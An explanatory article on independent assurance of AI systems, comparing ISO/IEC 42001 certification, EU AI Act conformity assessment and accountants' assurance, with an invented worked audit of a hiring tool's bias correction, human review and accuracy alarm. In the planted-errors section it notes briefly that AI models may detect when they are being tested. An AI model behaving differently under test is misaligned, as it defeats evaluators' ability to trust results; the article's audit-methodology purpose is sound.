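# Independent assurance of AI systems against ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and national law

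## What independent assurance of an AI system means

Independent assurance of an AI system means that an outside person or firm examines the system or the organisation behind it, compares the findings with stated requirements, and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. A bank might want such a conclusion before it buys software that scores borrowers, and a regulator might want one about a program that ranks job applicants. Neither can easily inspect the product, and the seller has an interest in praising it.

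Much of the practice of independent AI assurance comes from two older trades, accounting and conformity assessment. Accountants give opinions on company accounts, and they have extended the same method to greenhouse gas figures, internal controls and compliance with laws. In conformity assessment, laboratories, inspectors and certification bodies check products and management systems against standards. Both trades now offer services for AI, each with its own vocabulary. A newer group of researchers and firms tests AI models directly.

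### The standard, the Act and national law

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a voluntary standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. An organisation that meets the standard can obtain a certificate. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that the standard concerns the organisation's processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

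The EU AI Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on intended purpose and includes systems used for hiring and credit scoring. The provider of such a system (the party that places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that EU product law already covers.

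National and local laws vary far more. New York City requires an independent "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, one of several contrasting regimes in *AI assessments*, a paper by the accounting firm EY and two accountancy bodies. Colorado repealed and replaced its AI statute in 2026. Virginia ordered a feasibility study for a scheme of independent verification organisations for AI, according to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026).

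### The parties

Accountants have set out the roles in most detail. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by their international standard-setter, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results. Under the standard and its accompanying framework, every engagement has at least three parties: the organisation responsible for the subject, the reviewer, and the people who will use the report. The reviewer cannot hold either of the other two roles. The responsible organisation may also use the report, but it cannot be the only user.

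The other user can be in the same company. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, gives the example of a client that wants assurance about its own operations for its own use. Management is responsible for the operations, the board is responsible for the organisation as a whole, and the two count as separate parties.

Somebody also has to commission the review and somebody has to measure the subject, and for AI these jobs may fall to different organisations. Brown, of the audit firm BABL AI, describes an arrangement in which a developer answers for the system, a specialist firm measures its behaviour, and a regulator or corporate customer both commissions the review and relies on the result. If a company has already measured its own tool's selection rates and the reviewer checks those figures, accountants call the work an attestation engagement.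 In a direct engagement, the reviewer also takes the measurements. The IAASB accepts that this has a drawback, because the reviewer is still independent of the company but is now checking its own measurements.

### Independence and accreditation

Whether a review counts as independent depends on who controls it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard of the certification trade, defines a first-party activity as one that an organisation performs on itself or on what it provides. A customer who checks a supplier performs a second-party activity. A third-party activity is performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. An outside consultant who carries out internal audits on a company's behalf and under its control is still performing a first-party activity.

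Some writers on AI define "third party" more loosely than ISO/IEC does. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) applies the term to anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A company's own internal audit department could qualify under that wording, but not under ISO/IEC's definition.

Accreditation exists because an independent assessor may still lack the necessary skill. An authorised body examines a certification body or laboratory and formally confirms that it is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific activities. A body accredited to issue information-security certificates is therefore not automatically accredited to certify AI management systems. The accreditor's own authority may come from government, but ISO/IEC also allows it to come from contracts or market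 acceptance, so a buyer has reason to check its source. ISO does not issue certificates itself. According to its web page *Conformity assessment*, companies that want one must go to an external certification body.

Accountants work under different checks: a code of ethics for the individual and quality management rules for the firm. A competent reviewer from another profession may also report under ISAE 3000 if requirements at least as demanding apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a new accreditation programme for auditors of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

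### Subject, criteria, evidence and conclusion

The subject is whatever the reviewer examines, which may be a model's outputs, a single process or a whole organisation. The IAASB requires that people can identify the subject and measure it consistently. AI makes this somewhat harder because the subject keeps changing. In *Assessing AI*, a Center for Democracy & Technology report, Bogen (2025) asks auditors to disclose which version of a system they examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can mislead within days or weeks.

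Criteria are the requirements against which the reviewer judges the subject. The IAASB requires them to be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, meaning that different reviewers would reach reasonably similar results in similar circumstances. Vague expectations fail these tests. Brown gives the example of a vendor's claim that its system is fair, which nobody can audit, though a reviewer can check whether selection rates for demographic groups stay within a defined tolerance. The choice of criteria also affects the result. In the IAASB's example, a company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved or by repeat purchases and get different results. Measuring fairness in hiring raises the same difficulty, with more at stake. Criteria from a law or a recognised expert body are presumed suitable if they are relevant to the users. In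 Brown's judgement, most criteria for AI do not yet have that standing, so the reviewer has to assess them case by case.

The reviewer can gather evidence by inspecting records, observing people at work, asking questions, seeking confirmation from outsiders, recalculating figures, repeating a procedure, or analysing data for inconsistent results. A large quantity of evidence may not make up for poor quality. Accountants may also accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, which limits what they can detect if a company sets out to deceive them. An AI model's outputs also vary from run to run, and Brown considers it unsettled how many of them make a sufficient sample.

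The reviewer gives the conclusion in a written report, and it may be unfavourable. A reviewer who finds a material failing qualifies the conclusion, or makes it adverse if the failing is pervasive. A reviewer who cannot get the evidence may decline to give a conclusion, and a company that withholds necessary evidence cannot properly receive a clean report. Consulting is a different service because it provides advice rather than a conclusion. "Agreed-upon procedures" are also different, because an accountant performs a fixed list of checks and reports the facts, leaving the reader to judge them. The IAASB tells accountants not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on agreed-upon procedures, but that rule does not bind AI reviewers who work outside its standards.

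### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants give conclusions at two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion that the entity "has complied, in all material respects", with a given law. For limited assurance, the reviewer does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively. The model wording is that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the entity has failed to comply.

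A hurried reader could mistake a limited-assurance conclusion for a reasonable-assurance one. XRB's *ISAE (NZ) 3000 (Revised)* (2014), the New Zealand version of the standard, therefore requires a limited-assurance report to state that its level of assurance is substantially lower than that of a reasonable-assurance engagement. Limited assurance can range from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance, so the summary of the work done can matter more than the label.

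Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because reviewers test selectively, exercise judgement and rely on evidence that is mostly persuasive rather than conclusive. In some cases, they may also have to test whether safeguards over the reported information worked in practice. They are not allowed to switch to limited assurance simply because they lack the evidence for reasonable assurance. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are also unsuitable for the other.

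Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for frontier AI companies, with four "AI Assurance Levels". At each higher level, the reviewer has more access and relies less on the company's word. The researchers place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

### Four products that buyers confuse

| Product | What it examines | Form of the result |
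|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | An organisation's policies, processes and records for AI, against ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate, typically valid for three years with annual surveillance audits |
| Legal conformity assessment | A high-risk system's technical documentation and its provider's quality management, against the EU AI Act | A declaration of conformity, with a third-party assessment for certain systems |
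| Accountant's assurance report | Any suitable subject, against criteria available to the report's users | A written opinion at the limited or reasonable level |
| Technical evaluation | The behaviour of a model or system under test | Measurements and a description of failures, often with no overall conclusion |

A vendor of hiring software could hold all four, and a customer could easily mistake one for another. The certificate is probably the easiest to misread. Brown argues that an organisation can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, which a management-system audit will not catch. That may be slightly overstated, since an auditor who follows one system's records could notice that nobody had tested it for bias. Brown's firm also sells the system-level reviews that the argument favours. But the certificate covers the organisation's management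 system, so a customer who wants to know the model's selection rates has to look elsewhere. Dhiman, who declares no competing interest, makes a similar point about the law. Certification does not by itself establish that a high-risk system meets the AI Act, and Dhiman calls treating it as if it did "a category error with liability consequences".

The legal conformity assessment may involve no outside party. EY lists self-assessment as a route under the AI Act, with third-party assessment for certain applications. A provider can therefore complete the procedure lawfully without obtaining independent assurance. ISO/IEC notes that even a third party's statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

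An accountant's report is the most adaptable of the four, because the parties can fit it to a particular claim about a particular system. ISAE 3000 remains the general standard for such work, although sustainability reporting has its own standard, ISSA 5000 (IAASB, *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet*, 2025). According to Brown, whose firm lobbied for the approach, the European Commission modelled its audits of very large online platforms on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. Reviewers coped well with questions of procedure, such as whether a platform had a risk-management process, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, largely because suitable criteria did not exist.

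Technical evaluation examines that behaviour most directly. It includes benchmark tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or faulty outputs. Bogen observes that red-teaming can serve different aims. A search for unforeseen harms calls for a broad group of testers with few constraints, while a test of one safeguard may call for specialists and a fixed protocol. An open-ended search can find problems that no criteria anticipated, but without criteria it cannot show that the system meets a requirement. Developers can also evaluate their own products, but Brown treats assurance as a separate, additional step in which an independent reviewer weighs the test results and gives an opinion on them.

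### The dispute over "audit" and "assurance"

Writers on AI don't agree on what to call this work. Bogen finds that people often use auditing, assurance, evaluation and red-teaming interchangeably. EY treats "AI audits" and "AI assurance" as names for the same broad range of assessments, and notes that some people extend "audit" to include investigative journalism.

Kim and colleagues distinguish more sharply between audit and assurance. They use "audit" only for an examination of a system's outcomes, done mainly after deployment to find what is wrong. They use "assurance" for work that also covers the process that produced the outcomes, continues through the system's whole life and aims to improve it. They appeal to accounting, where they say an audit checks a business's statements and assurance examines the processes behind them. The accountants' framework offers little support for this,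 because it treats an audit of financial statements as one type of assurance engagement. ISO/IEC's vocabulary does not limit audits to outcomes either, and lists management systems and processes among the things that can be audited.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for reviews of a system's whole life. The "frontier AI auditing" that Brundage and colleagues describe is similarly broad. It includes a developer's security practices, its decision-making on safety and the systems it uses only in-house, most of which Kim and colleagues would call assurance.

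The idea of assurance as constructive work has practical consequences, although much of this disagreement is about labels. Kim and colleagues say assurance involves continuous work with the people around a system to reduce its risks. Accountants may include recommendations in an assurance report if they keep them clearly separate from the conclusion. They also treat self-review, in which reviewers judge their own earlier work, as a threat to objectivity. A reviewer who helps design a safeguard and later assesses it faces that threat, regardless of what the contract calls the service.

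## How a reviewer checks the safeguards of a hiring tool

In this invented case, whose figures are also invented, an employer uses a tool to rank applicants for customer-service jobs. The tool scores each person's CV and questionnaire, the employer interviews those with the highest scores, and everyone else receives a rejection. About 700 people apply each quarter and about 500 of them are turned down. The employer's board wants to know whether it can rely on three safeguards:

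- a correction for group differences, which the vendor applies in training so that inputs revealing an applicant's sex or ethnicity carry less weight
- human review of rejections, in which a recruiter checks each one before it goes out and can send the applicant to interview instead
- an alarm for falling accuracy, which emails the vendor's product manager when the tool's predictions get worse

The employer and the vendor must agree on a criterion for each safeguard before the reviewer tests anything. The impact ratio over a three-month period must be at least 0.80. Recruiters must reverse at least 90% of clearly wrong rejections. The alarm must go off within a month of accuracy falling below 75%. Accuracy here means the share of interviewed applicants whom the interviewers judge suitable, as the tool predicted.

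### Design, implementation and operation

Computer security guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps to break the problem down. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the assessor of a federal information system determines whether its safeguards are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The same three questions appear in *Special Publication 800-53A*, NIST's detailed manual of assessment procedures. NIST replaced the manual's fourth revision with the current edition, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), and warned when it published the draft that assessments are not about "checklists, simple pass/fail results".

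Accountants divide the work slightly differently. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and its *AS 2201* covers audits of a company's safeguards over financial reporting. An auditor tests design by asking whether a safeguard would prevent or detect errors if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. The auditor then tests whether the safeguard is operated as prescribed and whether the people operating it have that competence and authority.

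Neither document concerns hiring software, but their questions apply well to it. A reviewer needs to establish three things: whether the safeguard would reduce the risk if it worked as planned (design), whether the developers built it that way (implementation), and whether it worked over a period (operating effectiveness). NIST's "desired outcome" relates to more than one of these, because a bad outcome can come from a poor design or from a good design that people ignore. The board needs to know which, because it would fix a poor design by changing the safeguard and an ignored one by enforcing it.

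| Safeguard | Design | Implementation | Operating effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for group differences | Read the specification; interview the developers | Inspect the training code; confirm which model is live | Recalculate selection rates from raw logs; re-run the ranking without the correction |
| Human review of rejections | Check recruiters' instructions, time and authority | Try to send a rejection that nobody has reviewed | Sample the records; plant wrong rejections |
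| Alarm for falling accuracy | Work out which failures would change the accuracy figure | Inspect the threshold and the list of recipients | Trace past alerts; feed in degraded data |

The reviewer checks a safeguard's design first, because sampling six months of records is of little use if the safeguard could not have worked.

### The strength of different kinds of evidence

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST guide for organisations that handle sensitive government data, divides assessment methods into examining, interviewing and testing. To test a safeguard, assessors operate it under specified conditions and compare its actual and expected behaviour. The PCAOB ranks methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and independently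 performing the safeguard again. Asking people is never enough on its own to conclude that a safeguard works.

A developer's statement that the hiring tool's correction is switched on is weak evidence. A reviewer gets better evidence from a configuration file that shows the setting, and better still from a re-run that reproduces the corrected ranking.

Interviews are still useful for finding out where to look. In what accountants call a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and questions people at each step. Here the reviewer would follow one applicant from the uploaded CV to the rejection email. A recruiter might mention that on busy days the team approves rejections in bulk, which the reviewer would not learn from a policy document.

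The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a safeguard is not working than to conclude that it is. For example, a single walkthrough can be enough to show that a safeguard is not working if the reviewer finds unreviewed rejections going out, but a walkthrough that finds no problems is weak evidence that the safeguard works.

The reviewer also has to decide how closely and how widely to look. NIST treats these as separate choices, called depth and coverage, with three levels each: basic, focused and comprehensive. A reviewer could read every line of the correction's code but check only a few weeks of recruiters' decisions. NIST describes basic coverage as a representative sample, so the reviewer has to work out how many cases to check.

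### The correction for group differences

The reviewer judges the design by reading the specification and asking the developers which inputs they made less influential and why. Deleting the field for an applicant's sex achieves little if career breaks and sports clubs still reveal it. The reviewer also checks that the design is lawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, so a correction that added points for one group would fail this check in the United States.

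To check the implementation, the reviewer compares the training code with the specification, then confirms that the employer is running the model this code produced, for instance by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two model files. The second check is easy to forget, but it is needed because a vendor can write and test the correction properly and still leave an older model on the live server.

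To test operating effectiveness, the reviewer counts selections from the raw logs and ignores the vendor's summary. Before any recruiter intervened, the tool selected 72 of 300 applicants from one group and 120 of 400 from the other. The selection rates are 24% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.80 (0.24 ÷ 0.30). New York City's bias audits use the same kind of ratio.

That meets the criterion exactly. If the tool had selected one fewer person from the first group, the ratio would have been 0.79.

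The ratio also varies by chance from one set of applicants to the next. Statisticians estimate this variation using the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is the square root of 1/72 − 1/300 + 1/120 − 1/400, or about 0.128. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.251 on either side of the logarithm of 0.80, which converts back to an interval of about 0.62 to 1.03 for the ratio. The data are therefore compatible with both a severe disadvantage for the first group and no disadvantage.

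The reviewer's conclusion depends on how the parties worded the criterion. The tool passed if the criterion covers only these 700 people, for whom the ratio was 0.80, but the result is inconclusive if it covers how the tool treats similar applicants in general. A single quarter of data could hardly have settled the general question, because even identical selection rates (90 of 300 and 120 of 400) would have put the lower end of the interval just under 0.80. With ten times as many applicants and the original rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.74 and 0.87. The result would still be inconclusive, because it is hard to tell which side of the threshold a tool is on when its true ratio is close to it.

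The reviewer re-runs the ranking to test only whether the correction makes a difference. The same 700 applicants go through a version of the model trained without the correction, which selects 60 from the first group and 132 from the second. The ratio drops to 0.61. Because both runs use the same applicants, a change in the pool cannot explain the improvement with the correction. The correction evidently has a substantial effect, but the reviewer cannot say that it is large enough.

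A useless tool can also have a good ratio. On average, selecting people at random would produce a ratio close to 1. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, therefore recommends simple stress tests alongside the fairness figures, such as submitting résumés that do not match the job or are stuffed with keywords. Selection rates would not show, for example, that the tool gives a top score to an experienced welder with no customer-service background because the résumé repeats the phrase "customer service".

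The reviewer should present 0.80 as a criterion agreed by the parties, not as a legal safe harbour. The figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978 and whose official standing is now in doubt. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has taken down its guidance on applying the law to AI hiring tools. According to the National Law Review, removing the guidance does not repeal the statute, which still covers practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. In 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that its guidelines on such unintended effects are unconstitutional. A proposal to rescind the guidelines then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective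 in January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

### Human review of rejections

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They argue that people can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have the power to take it. Without that power, staff are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it, and oversight creates an illusion of control.

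The reviewer therefore checks what the recruiters can see, how long they have and whether they can overrule the tool. This employer's design looks sound on paper. The instructions require recruiters to open the full CV, allow them three minutes for each case and let them send anyone to interview without a manager's approval. The implementation also passes. When the reviewer tries to send a rejection without a recruiter's sign-off, the software blocks it.

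To check whether every rejection was reviewed during the year, the reviewer draws 60 at random from about 2,000 and finds a sign-off on each. If a share p of all rejections had skipped review, the chance of drawing n cases without finding one of them would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 60 clean cases the bound is about 5%, so nearly 100 of the year's 2,000 rejections could still have skipped review.

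Smaller samples provide much weaker evidence. If the reviewer finds no failures in 25 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 11%. The reviewer needs 299 cases without a failure to lower it to 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a good approximation of the bound. The calculation is valid only if the reviewer, not the vendor, picked the cases, and did so at random from a complete list.

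One missing sign-off among the 60 would raise the bound to nearly 8%. To keep it at 5%, the reviewer would have needed 93 cases with only one failure. The PCAOB accepts that a safeguard can be effective without working perfectly every time, but the parties should agree on the tolerable failure rate and the sample size in advance, because a reviewer who keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable can no longer claim 95% confidence.

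Random selection is an inefficient way to find people whom the tool has harmed. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), researchers scored each decision for signs of bias and reviewed the highest scores first. The top 5% of decisions contained 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% in a random selection of the same size. They had to review 1% of decisions to find half of the harmed candidates, compared with 32% when they chose cases by group membership. A reviewer can use both random and targeted selection if the results stay separate, because targeted cases are unrepresentative and cannot be put into the formula above.

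The 60 sign-offs show only that somebody clicked a button. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an organisation for US public-company auditors, says a sign-off by itself offers "little or no evidence" that a review was effective. Auditors have to look at the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate problems, and at the conclusions they reached.

Recruiters may well miss the tool's mistakes. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites an experiment in which about 60% of participants failed to recognise a biased hiring algorithm, even when prompted to look for bias. Better software may not help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, describes earlier research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI and performed worse than inexperienced colleagues with higher-quality AI. The evidence of excessive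 trust is mixed, however, because the same paper cites another study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

#### Planting errors

The most direct test is to give recruiters wrong rejections and count how many they catch. The reviewer creates 50 fictitious applicants who clearly meet every published requirement and marks them for rejection. Two experienced hiring managers, who take no part in the recruiters' work, confirm beforehand that each rejection is wrong. Otherwise the test would measure only whether recruiters share the reviewer's opinion. The reviewer mixes these applicants and 50 fictitious applicants who should clearly be rejected into the normal queue over several weeks.

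This kind of test takes place in a working system, and NIST cautions that assessment procedures can inadvertently disrupt an organisation's routine processing. Somebody senior has to authorise the test, and the employer must remove the fictitious applicants before they take up interview slots or distort the selection rates.

The recruiters reverse 20 of the 50 wrong rejections, a catch rate of 40% with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. They also reverse three of the 50 correct rejections, so they are not sending everyone to interview. Even the top of the interval is far below the agreed 90%. Fifty cases are plenty to show that the recruiters miss this target, but would have been barely enough to show that they meet it. To support a claim of 90% with 95% confidence, the recruiters would have had to catch at least 49.

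The safeguard exists, the software enforces it and the records are complete, but most of the mistakes still get through. If the tool wrongly rejects 50 real applicants in a quarter, recruiters who catch 40% of mistakes would rescue about 20 of them. The true figure may well be lower, since the planted mistakes were obvious and real ones may be subtle. Recruiters who suspected a test might also have taken more care than usual. Tests of AI models have a similar problem when the model detects the test.

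The software's logs show that recruiters opened the full CV in only 22 of the 50 cases, and in those they caught 18 mistakes. In the other 28 cases they looked only at the tool's score and short explanation, and they caught two. Under the PCAOB's definitions, this is a deficiency in operation, because the procedure was reasonable but the recruiters did not follow it. If they had read every CV and still missed 30 mistakes, the deficiency would have been in the design.

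A reviewer can't tell from the logs why the recruiters stopped reading. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, warns that an interface can fix people's attention on the score or make unsupported reasons look authoritative. It suggests an experiment that compares people working alone, people shown only a prediction, and people shown a prediction with reasons linked to evidence. The researcher would measure the quality of their decisions and whether they defer to the tool more for some groups than for others.

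The reviewer can use the planted cases for a rough version of the last check. If the recruiters caught 14 of 25 mistakes for one group and 6 of 25 for the other, human review would be adding to the unfairness that the correction is meant to reduce. With so few cases per group, the reviewer should run a larger test before reporting that as a firm conclusion.

Counting how often recruiters overrule the tool is a poor way to measure human review, because the count does not show whether they overruled it when it was wrong and left it alone when it was right. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to make worse hires.

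### The alarm for falling accuracy

When a security requirement lets the organisation choose a value, such as how long an account may stay inactive, Ross and Pillitteri have the assessor first check that the organisation has chosen one. A reviewer can check the alarm in the same way. The vendor has defined the accuracy measure, set the threshold at 75% and named the product manager as the recipient. The reviewer inspects the configuration, finds the correct threshold and confirms that the product manager still works for the vendor.

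The alarm has not gone off in the past year, which could mean that accuracy never fell or that the alarm is broken. The PCAOB does not let auditors infer that a safeguard is effective merely because they found no errors; they have to test it directly. The reviewer therefore loads scrambled scores into a copy of the system to push accuracy down to 60%, and the alarm email arrives within the hour.

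The alarm meets the agreed criterion, but it could still miss the most important failure, which is rejecting good applicants. The vendor calculates accuracy only from applicants who reached an interview, so the calculation leaves out anyone the tool wrongly rejected. The tool could turn away more and more good applicants while the accuracy figure stayed at 80%.

Average accuracy can also hide a decline for one group. Suppose that a group makes up a tenth of the people interviewed, and accuracy for that group falls from 80% to 50% while everyone else's stays at 80%. Overall accuracy is then 77%, which is above the threshold, so nobody receives an email.

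The small sample is a third problem. The employer interviews only about 64 people a month on the tool's recommendation, so a tool whose true accuracy is a steady 80% would trigger a false alarm about one month in eight. If true accuracy fell to 70%, the alarm would fail to go off nearly one month in four. A longer measuring period would reduce both kinds of error but delay the warning.

The vendor built the alarm correctly and it operates as designed, but the design does not fit its purpose. The criterion was also incomplete, a fault that the IAASB's rules on suitable criteria are meant to prevent. The reviewer should report both problems even though the alarm passed. To fix the design, the employer could interview a small random selection of the applicants whom the tool ranked low, and the vendor could then calculate accuracy for them and for each group separately.

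### What a model update does to old evidence

Two months after the review, the vendor retrains the model on newer applications. The board must then decide how much of the review still applies to the retrained model.

Financial auditors sometimes rely on an earlier test of an automated safeguard, a practice the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The auditor must verify that the safeguard has not changed since that test, and the company's rules on program changes and access must be effective. Benchmarking works best for stable software and depends on the data staying the same in relevant ways. The PCAOB gives the example of a safeguard designed for a file of positive amounts, which stops being effective once negative amounts appear. A safeguard in a hiring tool could likewise stop being effective if the employer started recruiting in another country, even if nobody changed the model.

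Under NIST's fourth revision, assessors weigh three things before reusing earlier results: what has changed, how much time has passed, and how independent the earlier assessor was. After a change, they can concentrate on the safeguards it may have affected instead of starting again.

The retraining affects the correction most here, because the ratio of 0.80 describes a model that the employer no longer uses. The reviewer can run the old applicants' data through the new model as a quick check, but needs new applicants to see how it performs in practice. The vendor may offer to repeat the calculation itself. NIST considers it inappropriate to reuse a self-assessment where the current review requires more independence, so the board should treat the vendor's figures as provisional.

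The software that blocks unreviewed rejections has not changed, so the evidence on how human review was implemented still holds. The 40% catch rate is less certain, even though the recruiters and their instructions are the same. If the new model makes fewer obvious mistakes, recruiters may pay less attention, as the research on "falling asleep at the wheel" would suggest, and catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. The employer will not know unless it plants errors again.

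The alarm's threshold and recipient are also unchanged, but quickly repeating the test with scrambled scores would confirm that the alarm reads the new model's output.

An update in the middle of a review also weakens the sample. If the vendor had replaced the sign-off software halfway through the year, the 60 clean cases might have split into 30 before the change and 30 after. The upper bound for the current version would then be about 10% instead of 5%.

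None of this helps unless the employer learns of the update. NIST notes that organisations often lack control over external systems and cannot see enough of how suppliers build and assess them, and it tells assessors to look at the contract. This employer's contract should require the vendor to announce every change to the model and to keep the old version available for comparison.

### Wording the findings

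Ross and Pillitteri give assessors two possible findings for each requirement, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second can mean either that the assessor found a problem or that they could not get enough information. The report on the hiring tool should distinguish between these, because the difference matters to a board. It should also give the dates, the model version and the number of cases, because each conclusion depends on them.

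| Part of the review | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Correction: implementation | "The model in use from 1 April to 30 June contained the correction that the vendor's specification describes." |
| Correction: operation | "The impact ratio for the quarter was 0.80, which met the criterion. The 95% interval of 0.62 to 1.03 is too wide to show whether the tool would meet it for similar applicants in general." |
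| Human review: records | "All 60 rejections in a random sample carried a recruiter's sign-off. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the year's rejections lacked one." |
| Human review: operation | "Recruiters reversed 20 of 50 planted wrong rejections (40%; 95% interval 28% to 54%). The safeguard did not meet the criterion of 90%, mainly because recruiters often did not open the CV." |
| Alarm: operation | "The alarm went off within one hour when the reviewer reduced accuracy to 60% in a copy of the system." |
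| Alarm: design | "The alarm cannot detect a rise in wrong rejections, because the accuracy figure excludes applicants who were not interviewed. The agreed criterion does not address this." |

The reviewer also has to say how serious each failing is. The PCAOB bases severity on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the safeguard will miss an error and on how large the error could be, not on whether an error has already happened. The employer therefore cannot dismiss the 40% catch rate by pointing out that no applicant has complained.

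A second safeguard can make a failing in the first less serious, but only if it is precise enough to catch what the first one misses. The alarm cannot make up for the failings of human review, because both let wrong rejections through. The reviewer would therefore have to give an adverse conclusion on the claim that the safeguards protect applicants from wrongful rejection. The vendor would probably prefer the sentence "A recruiter reviews every rejection before it is sent". The records largely support that sentence, but it would give the board entirely the wrong impression.

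## Certifying an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001

The reviewer of the hiring tool tested three safeguards around one product. If the vendor applied for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, auditors would examine how the company decides which safeguards its AI systems need, puts them in place, checks them and fixes the ones that fail. They might use the hiring tool as an example, but their conclusion would be about the company.

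### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO uses the same layout in ISO/IEC 27001, its information-security standard, and ISO 9001, its quality standard, so a company certified to either can adapt much of what it already has. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a study of AI that controls physical equipment, lists the subjects of the seven clauses. The right-hand column applies them to the hiring vendor.

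| Clause | Subject | What the vendor might show the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Which of its AI systems the management system covers, and whom they affect |
| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy that top management has approved, with named people responsible |
| 6 | Planning | A risk assessment, an impact assessment, objectives and a list of safeguards |
| 7 | Support | Staff training and up-to-date documents |
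| 8 | Operation | Records showing that staff applied the planned safeguards |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audits and a review by management |
| 10 | Improvement | What the company changed after something went wrong |

The risk assessment under clause 6 covers anything that could stop the company from meeting its objectives for AI, such as a biased model that drives away a customer. The impact assessment, also under clause 6, covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, so the company would have to consider the applicants whom its tool wrongly rejects. It then considers those consequences in its risk assessment. Dhiman notes that a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives more detail on impact assessments.

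Annex A of the standard lists 38 safeguards, and Annex B explains how to implement each one, according to *AI Governance and Assurance*, a webinar by two specialists at the certification body BSI (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026). The list includes a policy on responsible AI, checks on the origin and quality of data, testing before release, and monitoring afterwards. A company does not have to adopt all 38. It compares the list with its own risks, adds other safeguards if it needs them, and records its choices and reasons in the statement of applicability. For example, a firm that buys all its models ready-made might exclude some development safeguards.

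The standard sets no thresholds for results. A company is expected to define the data quality its systems need, but the standard gives no maximum error rate. The hiring vendor would likewise choose its own minimum for the impact ratio, or set none if it could defend that decision to the auditors.

### The certification body and its auditors

Certification bodies follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, from 2015, applies to management systems of every kind, and ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as a supplement to it for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, examines certification bodies using an April 2026 checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which contains most of the text of both standards. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* shows that the equivalent US board also requires ISO/IEC 42006.

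ISO published the AI audit rules only in July 2025. The cloud provider AWS had announced its certificate in November 2024, and the AI developer Anthropic (2025) announced its own in January 2025, so neither company's first audit could have followed the published version.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every auditor to have an education equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and, within the past five years, ten audit days or three management-system audits. One year of AI-related work is not much for someone who may have to judge a vendor's method of correcting for group differences. The standard partly compensates by requiring the team as a whole to understand machine learning, software development, bias and data quality. The certification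 body can add technical experts, who work under an auditor's direction.

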